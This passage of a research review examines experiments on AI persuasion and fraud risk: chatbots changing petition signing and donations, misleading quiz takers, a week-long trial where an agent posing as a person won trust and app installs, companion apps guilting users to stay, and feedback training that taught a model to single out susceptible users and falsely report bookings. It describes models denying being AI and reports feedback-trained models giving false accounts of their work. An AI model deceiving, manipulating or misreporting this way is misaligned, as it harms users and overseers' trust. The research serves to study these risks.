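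Participants' ratings of how much they had learned provide better evidence. The versions with the highest ratings also changed opinions most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but the ratings had no detectable relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). So a handful of versions was enough to detect a strong pattern, and the experiments found one only for opinions.

The likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions moved mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. Someone who has long disliked factory farming needs a push to sign now rather than more information about pigs.

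The second experiment tested eight ways of giving that push:

- stirring up empathy and outrage
- helping the participant plan when and how she would act
- describing her as a person who acts on her values
- leading her from small verbal commitments to larger ones
- having her imagine regretting it if she did nothing
- giving facts about the issue
- giving facts about what one person's action achieves
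- letting the model choose freely among all of these

The free choice raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and verbal commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue raised it the least (16.2), although they were among the best for changing opinions.

The techniques differed by at most 7.5 points, so having a persuasive conversation mattered much more than which technique the AI used. In the first experiment, prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200 got about as many signatures as the carefully chosen information prompt. Someone who wanted to use an AI to get small favours from sympathetic people would not need to know much psychology.

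### Giving money to charity

A donation is closer to what a scammer wants. In the last of their contests with skilled persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants each chatted with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral subject. Afterwards, they decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

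The AI raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21.3p above the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average. Most of the AI's 14.7p lead came from larger gifts, because the extra donors could give at most £1 each and so account for no more than 6p of it.

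The effect was also much larger than the one on donations in the petition experiment, where people gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus. The experiments used different charities and models. They also gave the AI different instructions, and an AI may mostly increase the particular act it is told to pursue.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants a new £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable, so a fundraiser who wanted regular donations would have had to persuade people again. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser, but the data were consistent with anything from 2.2p less to 5.0p more.

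### Following bad advice at a cost

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that tried to talk people into answers that would lose them money. This is less benign than persuading people to give to Save the Children, a real charity that is reasonable to support.

Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others could chat during each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software randomly told this partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

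| Quiz takers | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | – |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 12.2 points |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% | 7.8 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, it lowered people's accuracy about twice as much as a human did. People chose that answer 46% of the time, but this figure overstates Claude's influence, because people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong.

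In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, and partly different questions, bad advice lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. Both models date from late 2024 and are well behind current ones. The experiment shows that AI could already mislead people in ways that hurt them, but it is a poor guide to how well today's models would do it.

The advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Participants' rate of compliance with Claude began about 13 percentage points above the rate with human persuaders and fell by roughly a point with each question, while the human rate held steady. The fall was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Some participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance was 72.6% before such an experience and 60.5% after it. The same experience with a human persuader made no measurable difference.

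Liu and colleagues interpret this as people learning to discount an AI once they have seen it be unreliable. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a weakness in any scam that needs many separate lies. Quiz takers sometimes know the answer and can catch a lie, but a scammer can reduce that risk by lying about things the target cannot know, such as who he is.

### Whether facts help people act

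The petition and donation experiments appear to conflict on how well facts get people to act. Facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures, yet the AI that raised so much for Save the Children had been prompted to use facts.

The donation prompt asked for a different kind of fact, concrete information about what an individual gift achieves, which helps people decide whether to act. Facts about an issue help people decide whether the cause is good, and the people most likely to sign had already decided that. Facts about what one person's action achieves were not unusually powerful in the petition experiment either, where they did less well than planning or verbal commitments.

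The donation experiment also gave the AI only one prompt, so it can't show that the facts produced the gifts. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven influences the researchers asked about. The gap was widest for help in planning how to act, at 15.0 points, and was 10.3 points for facts about what a gift achieves. These ratings are weak evidence, since people who have just been generous may rate their partner highly on everything.

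Two studies in which AI gave advice rather than trying to persuade also suggest that information has little effect by itself. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize with a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI was not instructed to favour either side. It wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and offered more facts, and participants found its advice much more convincing. Those it advised pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

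The other study, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gave 400 South Korean employees an AI recommendation for investing an imaginary pension. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference to how closely they followed the recommendation.

These results don't show that facts hinder action, since even the weakest petition strategy added 16 points. The number of claims predicted changes of opinion well, but it doesn't seem to be what gets people to act, and it isn't clear what does. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" was correlated with compliance in the quiz, but in the later policy contests the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and still won.

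An agent posing as a person may need to write short messages at a human pace. Those limits erased the AI's lead over coached debaters, but they may hinder a scammer less if claims matter less for actions than for opinions. Nobody has yet tested a slowed AI on signatures or donations.

### From a small favour to a fraud

People who worry about AI fraud often cite persuasion experiments as evidence. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

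1. A short conversation with an AI can get people to do things they would not otherwise have done.
2. An AI that can get a pound out of someone can also get a large sum.
3. It can do so for a false purpose as well as for an honest one.
4. It can do so with wary strangers as well as with people who have agreed to take part in research.
5. Therefore an AI can talk strangers out of large sums of money by deception.

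The petition and donation experiments establish the first premise, at least for people paid to have the conversation. The other three premises are extrapolations, and some have better evidence than others.

The step to larger sums has the least support. The petition experiment varied the bonus at random, and the conversation raised donations by 12p when the bonus was £2 or £4, compared with 8p overall. The effect persisted with larger bonuses, but even £4 is a small sum.

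A shopping experiment gives more reason for doubt. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose a free e-book, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot told to promote them. The researchers then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Only about a third kept the book, and the chatbot's persuasion had no measurable effect on that share. In a pilot with a $2 offer, nearly everyone took the cash.

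As Salvi and colleagues point out, people who had been steered towards a book stood by it as often as people who had chosen without being steered, so the persuasion was not just superficial. But a fraudster needs the victim to part with money, and the AI changed which free book people picked without making them more willing to give up a dollar for it.

Studies with larger sums don't fill the gap. In Choi and colleagues' pension experiment, people who got an aggressive recommendation ended up with riskier portfolios than people who got a cautious one. The difference in risk was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. That is a lot of influence over a large decision, but the money was imaginary. In Maier and colleagues' study, the £97 was real, though only for a lottery winner, and the AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

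This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, in long-running scams, scammers rarely ask for the whole sum at once. In romance-baiting, each deposit may look like a small step from the one before. The success of verbal commitments in the petition experiment is consistent with this gradual approach, but those commitments led to one signature within one chat, and no experiment here followed people from a small payment to a large one. Second, the experiments report averages, and a request for £10,000 could fail with nearly everybody and still be profitable.

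**False purposes.** The evidence is better here. The quiz shows people acting on falsehoods to their own detriment, and Akbulut and colleagues got people to spend bonus money on things the researchers had invented. Participants could donate to a civic charity, invest in a pair of funds, or pay for a trial of a food supplement. Beforehand, some had read one-sided cards, while others had talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side under instructions either not to deceive or to use manipulative cues such as fear and guilt.

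| Use of the bonus | After reading cards | After AI told not to deceive | After AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the charity | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Invested in the funds | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Paid for the supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The differences between the cards and the AI are statistically significant only for investing. Even there, the AI's advantage over the cards was much smaller for actions than for beliefs. Among people who had first preferred the other fund, 35% switched preference after reading the cards and 62% to 65% after talking to the AI, a gap almost three times as large as the one for investing. The investment was also fairly safe, since participants believed they could double their £1 or $1 (the Indian version differed slightly) and would lose at most half of it.

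The manipulative instructions made no clear difference to what people did with their money in any of the three cases. This is mildly reassuring about psychological tricks, but much less so about fraud. If an AI can persuade people to put money into a non-existent fund by arguing politely for it, a scammer only has to lie about the fund's existence and can use ordinary persuasion for the rest.

Warnings seem to offer limited protection. When Salvi and colleagues told shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The difference could be due to chance. The quiz takers also knew that their partner might mislead them.

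But these warnings are mild, closer to hearing that a shop assistant has favourites than to suspecting that he is a thief. Research participants also have good reasons for trust that people approached by a stranger lack. They know that an established platform is running the session, that somebody has probably checked the study for safety, and that a donation made through it should reach the charity. A scammer has to fake all of these assurances before his request is worth considering.

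A scammer also has to find people who will talk to him. Study participants are paid to stay in the conversation, whereas hardly anyone took up the political chats that Chen and colleagues advertised. But the extra signatures in the petition experiment came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Similarly, people who are already looking for a job, an investment or a partner may be much less wary of a scammer than the average stranger would be.

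No experiment described here changes all three conditions at once. In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, a chat partner asks participants to install an app after days of friendly messages. This is closer in form to a real scam, but these participants also had nothing to lose.

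## Keeping up a relationship for days: the scam trial

The persuasion experiments described so far ended within minutes, while the friendly part of a romance-baiting scam lasts for weeks. A program that does well in one conversation can fail the next day if it doesn't remember its target. Gressel and colleagues built an agent that could keep up an acquaintance over several days. Posing as a person, it texted volunteers for a week and then asked them for a favour. They ran the trial in early 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in August 2026.

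### What an agent needs to stay in touch

Suppose a woman tells a new acquaintance on Monday that she has a job interview on Wednesday. A friend would ask on Wednesday evening how it went. An agent needs several things to do the same.

The agent has to remember the interview. In the trial, it worked from summaries of earlier days plus the latest messages word for word. Summaries leave things out, and the agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice. Participants readily accepted its apologies for being forgetful.

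An agent that keeps up a relationship for days also has to keep track of the date and time. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a system in which a language model poses as a potential victim so that researchers can study real scammers. In early tests, before the researchers gave the model the local time, it said good morning in the evening and discussed weekend plans in the middle of the week. It also resumed conversations after a gap of several days without apologising, as a person would have done.

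Sometimes the agent has to write first, which takes little more than a timer. It's harder to decide what to do if the other person doesn't answer, since they may be busy, upset, or tired of the conversation. In the trial, a separate model read the chat after a long silence and judged whether the participant seemed open to more or had said goodnight. If they seemed open, the agent sent a light message to restart the conversation. CHATTERBOX instead stops writing when the other person does, because its designers didn't want to bother anyone who had contacted it by mistake.

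Finally, the agent needs a consistent character, so it can't claim to be an only child on Monday and mention a sister on Thursday. Its messages also have to look like a person's. Models tend to write long, faultless messages and send them immediately, whereas the agent in the trial wrote informally, 10 to 30 words at a time, and waited minutes before replying.

To keep up the character, the AI also had to deny being an AI when participants asked. The WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) describes a later test in which the same researchers had newer models pose as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. When simply asked, ChatGPT 5.5 admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude Opus 5 never did, but both admitted it when the other person told them that the deception was unethical.

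### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from the lead author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 in the main trial, and ten of those 32 withdrew before the end. The remaining 22 were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. They were aged from 18 to over 65, and most had a university degree.

These participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each of them texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both partners were people, but one was the agent, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The other was someone from the university who had six hours of training and texted as part of their job.

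Both partners played a character of the opposite sex to the participant, though the conversations stayed platonic. They followed a week-long plan, based on scammers' handbooks, that began with small talk and moved on to more personal subjects. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app.

At the end of the week, before learning about the AI, participants rated both partners from 1 to 5 on a set of short questionnaires. The statements covered emotional trust ("I would be able to confide in" the partner), reliability, trust in online conversation, and a sense of connection. The researchers averaged the ratings into one trust score.

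According to Greenberg, the AI scored 3.78 for trust and the human partners 3.31. If people trusted the two equally, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.007. The margin of error implied by that probability is consistent with a true gap of about 0.1 to 0.8 points. The AI clearly led on emotional trust and connection, but its leads on reliability and online trust could be chance.

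According to the paper, participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the human partner, although the instructions asked them to spend the same minimum time with each. One participant called the AI's company "almost addictive".

When the request came, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. Out of 22 people, that is 10 against 4.

During the week, some participants had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but only one concluded without help that it was an AI. But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked which, 20 of the 22 participants chose correctly.

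Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew all along. That would explain why the answer felt obvious, but not why so many participants got it right, since only about 11 of the 22 would have guessed correctly if the two partners had been indistinguishable. The participants must have had real clues, and they failed to use them because they had no reason to wonder whether a partner was a machine. A warning at the start might therefore have changed the result considerably.

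The trial also complicates the findings about political debate, where AI lost its lead over coached debaters once researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. The scam trial's agent was slow and brief throughout, and people still trusted it more than the human partner. Gaining trust evidently doesn't depend on the volume of information the way arguing about policy does, though the human partners were much less skilled at their task than the debaters were at theirs.

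### How much 22 people can show

A trial this small can't pin down either compliance rate. With 10 out of 22, the true rate among people like these could plausibly lie anywhere between 27% and 65%. With 4 out of 22, it could lie between 7% and 39%. (These are 95% intervals, calculated by a method called Wilson's that suits small samples.)

The overlap between the two ranges doesn't settle whether the AI did better, because the same 22 people received both requests. Some people install whatever a friend suggests and others never install anything, so their responses don't show which partner was more effective. A paired test uses only the people who installed one app and refused the other.

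The paper calls the AI's compliance rate significantly higher, but it gives a paired test only for the trust scores. A paired test for the apps would depend on how many people installed both, which can't be worked out from the two percentages. At most four people did, since only four installed the human's app. The table shows every possibility.

| Installed both apps | Only the AI's | Only the human's | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
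|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The last column comes from the exact McNemar test, which treats each person who installed only one app as a fair coin toss. The middle row has ten such people, split eight to two. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 112 of them are at least that lopsided, which gives a probability of 0.11.

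If installing one app did not affect the chance of installing the other, about two people would have installed both. The overlap was probably larger, since some people are more obliging than others, but only an overlap of four brings the probability below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. So the evidence that people trusted the AI more is fairly good, and the evidence that they did more of what it asked is suggestive. The paper's summary and the press coverage both feature the weaker of these two main findings, the figure of 46% against 18%.

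### The withdrawals, the apps and the human partners

Nearly a third of the people who enrolled dropped out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to lack of time or interest and report that nobody left because of distress. Each participant talked with both the AI and the human, so the withdrawals can't have given the AI a more compliant group. They could still have inflated both installation rates. If none of the ten people who dropped out would have installed anything, the rates would fall to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

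Loss of interest is also hard to dismiss as unrelated to the experiment, because an agent that pursues people for a week is supposed to hold their interest. A scammer would count the people who drifted away as failures.

The apps are a more serious problem. The AI always recommended a productivity app, while the human always recommended a puzzle game. Since the fifth day, the AI had also been mentioning that it was helping a friend improve the app, so installing it on the seventh day was a small favour to someone the participant knew. Participants who preferred useful apps to games, or who would rather do a favour than accept a recommendation, would have been more likely to install the AI's app whether an AI or a human suggested it.

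The researchers told Greenberg that the two requests had to differ because identical ones would have made participants suspicious. That is reasonable, but the AI didn't have to recommend the same app to everyone. It could have recommended the puzzle game to half of the participants and the productivity app to the rest, with the human doing the reverse. Nobody would then have received the same request twice, and the effect of the app would have cancelled out.

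Gressel and colleagues argue that their volunteers, educated people from a university, are probably harder to fool than the people scammers look for, so the real danger may be greater. But both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, and installing an app for a researcher at a known university is much safer than installing one for a stranger. Participants also had to keep talking to be paid, so the trial didn't measure how many people would have answered the first message, or the tenth, without being paid.

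The paper describes human texters with six hours of training, though Greenberg's article calls the human texter an expert in romance scams. The paper also acknowledges that they lacked both the months of practice and the desperation of workers in a scam compound. A practised scammer might well have done better than 18%. The trial therefore shows that an AI outperformed conscientious amateurs, a lower standard than the professional canvassers and champion debaters in the persuasion contests.

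In another experiment, humans did better than a chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia study that randomly assigned 296 first-term students to spend two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, as 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* notes.

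Those students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with either kind of partner, according to Gizmodo, whereas the traffic in the scam trial was lopsided. This may be because each student had a single partner, while the scam trial made two partners compete for one person's attention. It may also be because a fellow student who is new and lonely wants the conversation, while someone texting as part of a job may not. The experiment measured loneliness rather than trust, and nobody asked the students for a favour, but its results are a reason not to conclude that AI makes the better companion over any stretch of days.

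The agent is also out of date. Anthropic told Greenberg that the Claude model in the trial is no longer available and that the company now tests new models on simulated romance scams before release. Today's models are far more capable, and may also be more likely to refuse to take part in a scam.

### Persistence or attentiveness

The trial didn't test persistence, though it is often taken as evidence that AI is persistent. The language model and the human partner both stayed in touch with participants for seven days and followed a plan for the week. They differed in all the ways a language model differs from a busy employee, including warmth, patience, quick interest in whatever the participant said, and readiness to restart a flagging chat. Any of these could explain a difference in outcome.

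The questionnaires suggest that attentiveness helped the AI win trust. Two of the three statements about emotional trust ask whether the partner would want to listen, and the AI's lead was clearest on that scale. Participants praised it as a good listener who took an interest in everything. The share of messages is harder to interpret. The researchers take it as a sign that people preferred the AI, but even someone who is only being polite will reply more to a partner who asks more questions and breaks more silences.

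The trial involved little persistence in the stricter sense of returning to a person who has said no. The request came on the last day, so neither partner could try again on a later day.

An AI posing as a human can also win people over without persistence. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students spend 15 minutes trading answers to set questions with a partner, using a procedure psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, some from real students and some from PaLM 2, an old Google model, writing as invented students. When the questions were personal and participants believed the partner was human, the AI's answers made them feel closer than the real students' answers did, the opposite of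 what the researchers had predicted.

The researchers attribute the closeness to the AI disclosing more about itself. Its answers were written in advance, so it couldn't listen, remember or follow up, and a single exchange of personal disclosures was enough to create the closeness. Participants felt less close when told that their partner was an AI, partly because they put less effort into their own answers.

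A much larger trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, comes closest to separating the causes. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to what they knew was an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied the AI's warmth by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity, producing five versions that ranged from cold and formal to openly eager for friendship. They separately randomized whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

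On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones, felt 10.3 points better understood, and were 6.0 points sadder when the conversations ended. Moderate warmth worked best, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues suspect that displays of emotion and claims of lived experience seem wrong coming from a machine. If so, an agent posing as a human might be able to show more warmth without putting people off.

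Memory made no measurable difference to how much participants liked the AI, and most of its other effects were small or absent. Participants did notice it, rating the AI's recall at 84 out of 100 with a memory and 33 without one. For an agent posing as a person, memory may mainly help prevent embarrassing mistakes.

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Participants also felt less understood from week to week. Yet their sadness at parting grew, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. So for some participants, attachment deepened while enjoyment faded, which would be worrying if a scammer were running the AI.

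To see how repeated conversations affect people, Kirk and colleagues compared these people with 1,506 others who had only one conversation. After a month of conversations, participants had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took extra time. But the researchers didn't assign people to the long or short study at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. No one asked the participants to install an app or hand over money.

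### An experiment that would isolate persistence

A proper test of persistence would use the same AI, character and request for everyone. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would get an agent that writes first and follows up after silences, and the other half would get one that only replies. Within each half, some would have a warm, attentive agent and others a civil, neutral one. The effect of persistence would be the difference in compliance between people with persistent agents and people with equally warm agents that only reply.

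Existing studies already contain most of the parts needed for such a trial. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for instance, gave American adults 12 conversations over three weeks with an AI that flattered them, challenged them or stayed neutral. All three groups had the same number of conversations, so differences between them must come from the AI's manner. A test of persistence needs to keep the manner fixed and vary the number of contacts instead.

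The trial should also make the request to some participants on the first day, to show how many would agree without any relationship. Among those who refuse, the agent should contact a random half again a day or two later. If more people in that half than in the other eventually install the app, persistence after a refusal works, regardless of how charming the agent is.

Measuring trust more than once would also help. The scam trial measured it only at the end, so it can't show whether trust built up over the week or was there by the second evening. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 students through ten daily conversations with an AI and questioned them after each one. That is the right schedule, but the study had few participants and no human partner for comparison.

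Such an experiment would need around 600 participants, less than a third of the number in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues. Each side of a comparison needs about 290 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 20% to 30%, and the same participants can be used for both the persistence comparison and the warmth comparison.

### Suspicious people and real money

Participants in all these trials had little to lose, but the scammers who wrote to CHATTERBOX risked wasting their time, and many suspected a trap. The system talked with 568 of them over seven weeks in the summer of 2025. Conversations that got past the first few exchanges lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days and ran to 487 messages. In most of these longer conversations, the scammer tried to check whether the supposed victim was real, and in a fifth the scammer asked for a selfie.

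The scam trial is the best evidence that a disguised AI can stay in character for longer than a week with somebody who is on guard. It doesn't show that AI can keep a reluctant person talking, because the scammers did the pursuing and hoped to be paid. Spokoyny and colleagues also had staff help the program by approving its replies at the start of each conversation and checking in after every ten further messages from the scammer.

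In debt collection, by contrast, the AI keeps calling reluctant people about real money. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers through the fifth day after a missed payment and to human callers from the sixth. The rest had human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI had recovered 12 percentage points less of the money owed than the human callers had. The gap shrank to 2 points by the tenth day and 0.8 points after a month, and was almost as large a year later.

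The AI callers date from around 2021 and were far cruder than a current model, so the size of the gap means little now. They also made almost one fewer call a day than the human callers, so the comparison partly measures persistence. A more durable finding is that, in the first calls borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with human callers, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. The researchers suggest that people don't feel bound by a promise to a machine. If that is the reason, an agent that people take for a friend would not have this problem.

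## Pressure on people that nobody asked the AI to apply

The AI debt collectors kept calling because a lender had programmed them to, and the agent in the scam trial followed its designers' plan. But an AI can also press people when nobody has told it to. This can happen when an app's makers designed it to keep its users, or when training rewarded a model for replies that please people at the time, whether or not those replies are good for them. It can also happen when somebody gets in the way of an agent working on a harmless task.

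The source of the pressure matters because the remedies differ. A scammer's instructions are written down somewhere, and a company can remove a feature it built, but even the developer may not know about a behavior the model learned in training.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye with guilt

Companion apps offer an artificial friend or partner, and many users say goodbye to it as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In the longest conversations, the share rose above half. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that a user is about to leave.

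To see how apps respond to that signal, the researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's summary calls the goodbyes "real farewells". After GPT-4o and the companion had exchanged four pairs of messages, the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a list and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

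| App | Manipulative replies (of 200) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and it falls to 31% with Flourish included. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer if left alone, or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In about 13%, the companion refused to let the user go, sometimes by acting out physical restraint.

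De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from training or from developers' instructions. The apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit from longer sessions. Flourish, which had no premium features to sell at the time, gave no such replies, which shows that a companion can let users say goodbye without pressuring them to stay. But it is only one app, and it differs from the rest in other ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and someone may have written a few of these to be possessive because users like that kind of fiction.

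The researchers then tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and the participant could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. The most effective manipulative reply was a hook, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say before they left. People who got it sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper fairly describes this as a 14-fold increase, but the baseline was close to zero and the gain was between three and four messages. Guilt had less effect, with people sending 0.93 messages when Jessie claimed to exist solely for them and begged them not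 to leave.

The researchers' analysis suggests that people stayed out of curiosity after the hook and out of anger after the more forceful replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters of these, participants repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, they gave the chatbot another turn by answering politely, sometimes reassuring it.

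None of this shows whether people came back the next day. A later experiment, in which people only read the exchange, suggests that the cruder tactics could make users want to leave. On a 100-point scale of intention to quit the app, people averaged 74 after the companion acted out restraining the user and 70 after it begged, compared with 46 after a neutral farewell. After the hook they averaged 43, no worse than after the neutral farewell. A company that watched only its usage figures would have reason to keep the hook, even if nobody there meant to manipulate anyone.

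### How approval can teach a model to single out susceptible users

Training can produce this kind of behaviour without anyone writing it into the product. Suppose a developer uses its customers' reactions to improve a chatbot:

1. The model answers many users, and its replies vary a little by chance.
2. Users give some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. A developer interested in engagement might instead count how many more messages the user sends.
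3. Training adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. The developer releases the adjusted model, collects new reactions and repeats the process.

The score doesn't record why a user liked a reply. If some users approve of harmful replies, and their messages contain clues that identify them, the model can score highest by giving harmful replies only to those users.

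An invented example shows why it hardly matters that such users are rare. A thousand people tell a chatbot that they are tempted to gamble their savings. The 980 who are independent-minded approve of honest advice 80% of the time and encouragement 10% of the time. The other 20, who depend heavily on the chatbot, approve of honest advice 30% of the time and encouragement 90% of the time.

| The chatbot's strategy | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
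|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the dependent users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The third strategy earns the most reward, and would even with two dependent users instead of 20, because being honest with everyone else doesn't reduce its reward. Having fewer dependent users makes the strategy harder to find during training, but not less rewarding.

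*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on user ratings can teach it to manipulate users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and give the ratings. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their urges while still giving the rest proper advice.

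In another setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that kept failing, and the user couldn't see the failures. Admitting them earned poor ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking people out of the trip, which is harder to catch. Adding ordinary safety training, even when it made up three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

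These experiments are two years old and involved no real users. The researchers assumed that susceptible users would reward harmful replies, so the results show how training on such users' feedback affects a model, not how common those users are. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the model more harmful. The model therefore learned which users to press. Rewarding a model when users return the next day might teach it to pursue them, but that is an extrapolation.

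Later work supports parts of this account. El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that misalignment (behaviour at odds with what developers intend) also emerges when models compete for an audience's favour. Some evidence also comes from real products. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a study of how users could deliberately alter a model through their ratings, cites OpenAI's disclosure that year about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, as a risk of learning from user feedback. One would expect sycophancy if most users reward agreement. It is much milder than singling out vulnerable people, and it doesn't show that any commercial model has learned to do so.

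### Helping a user to manipulate someone else

A model that never pressures anyone unprompted may still help a user do it. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tests for this with 110 requests. In half of them, the user wants to manipulate someone, for instance by keeping up a false identity or making an urgent plea for money sound reasonable. In the other half, the user suspects that someone is manipulating them. The requests cover five levels, from direct emotional manipulation to multi-step coercion. A good agent should refuse the manipulators without also refusing their potential victims.

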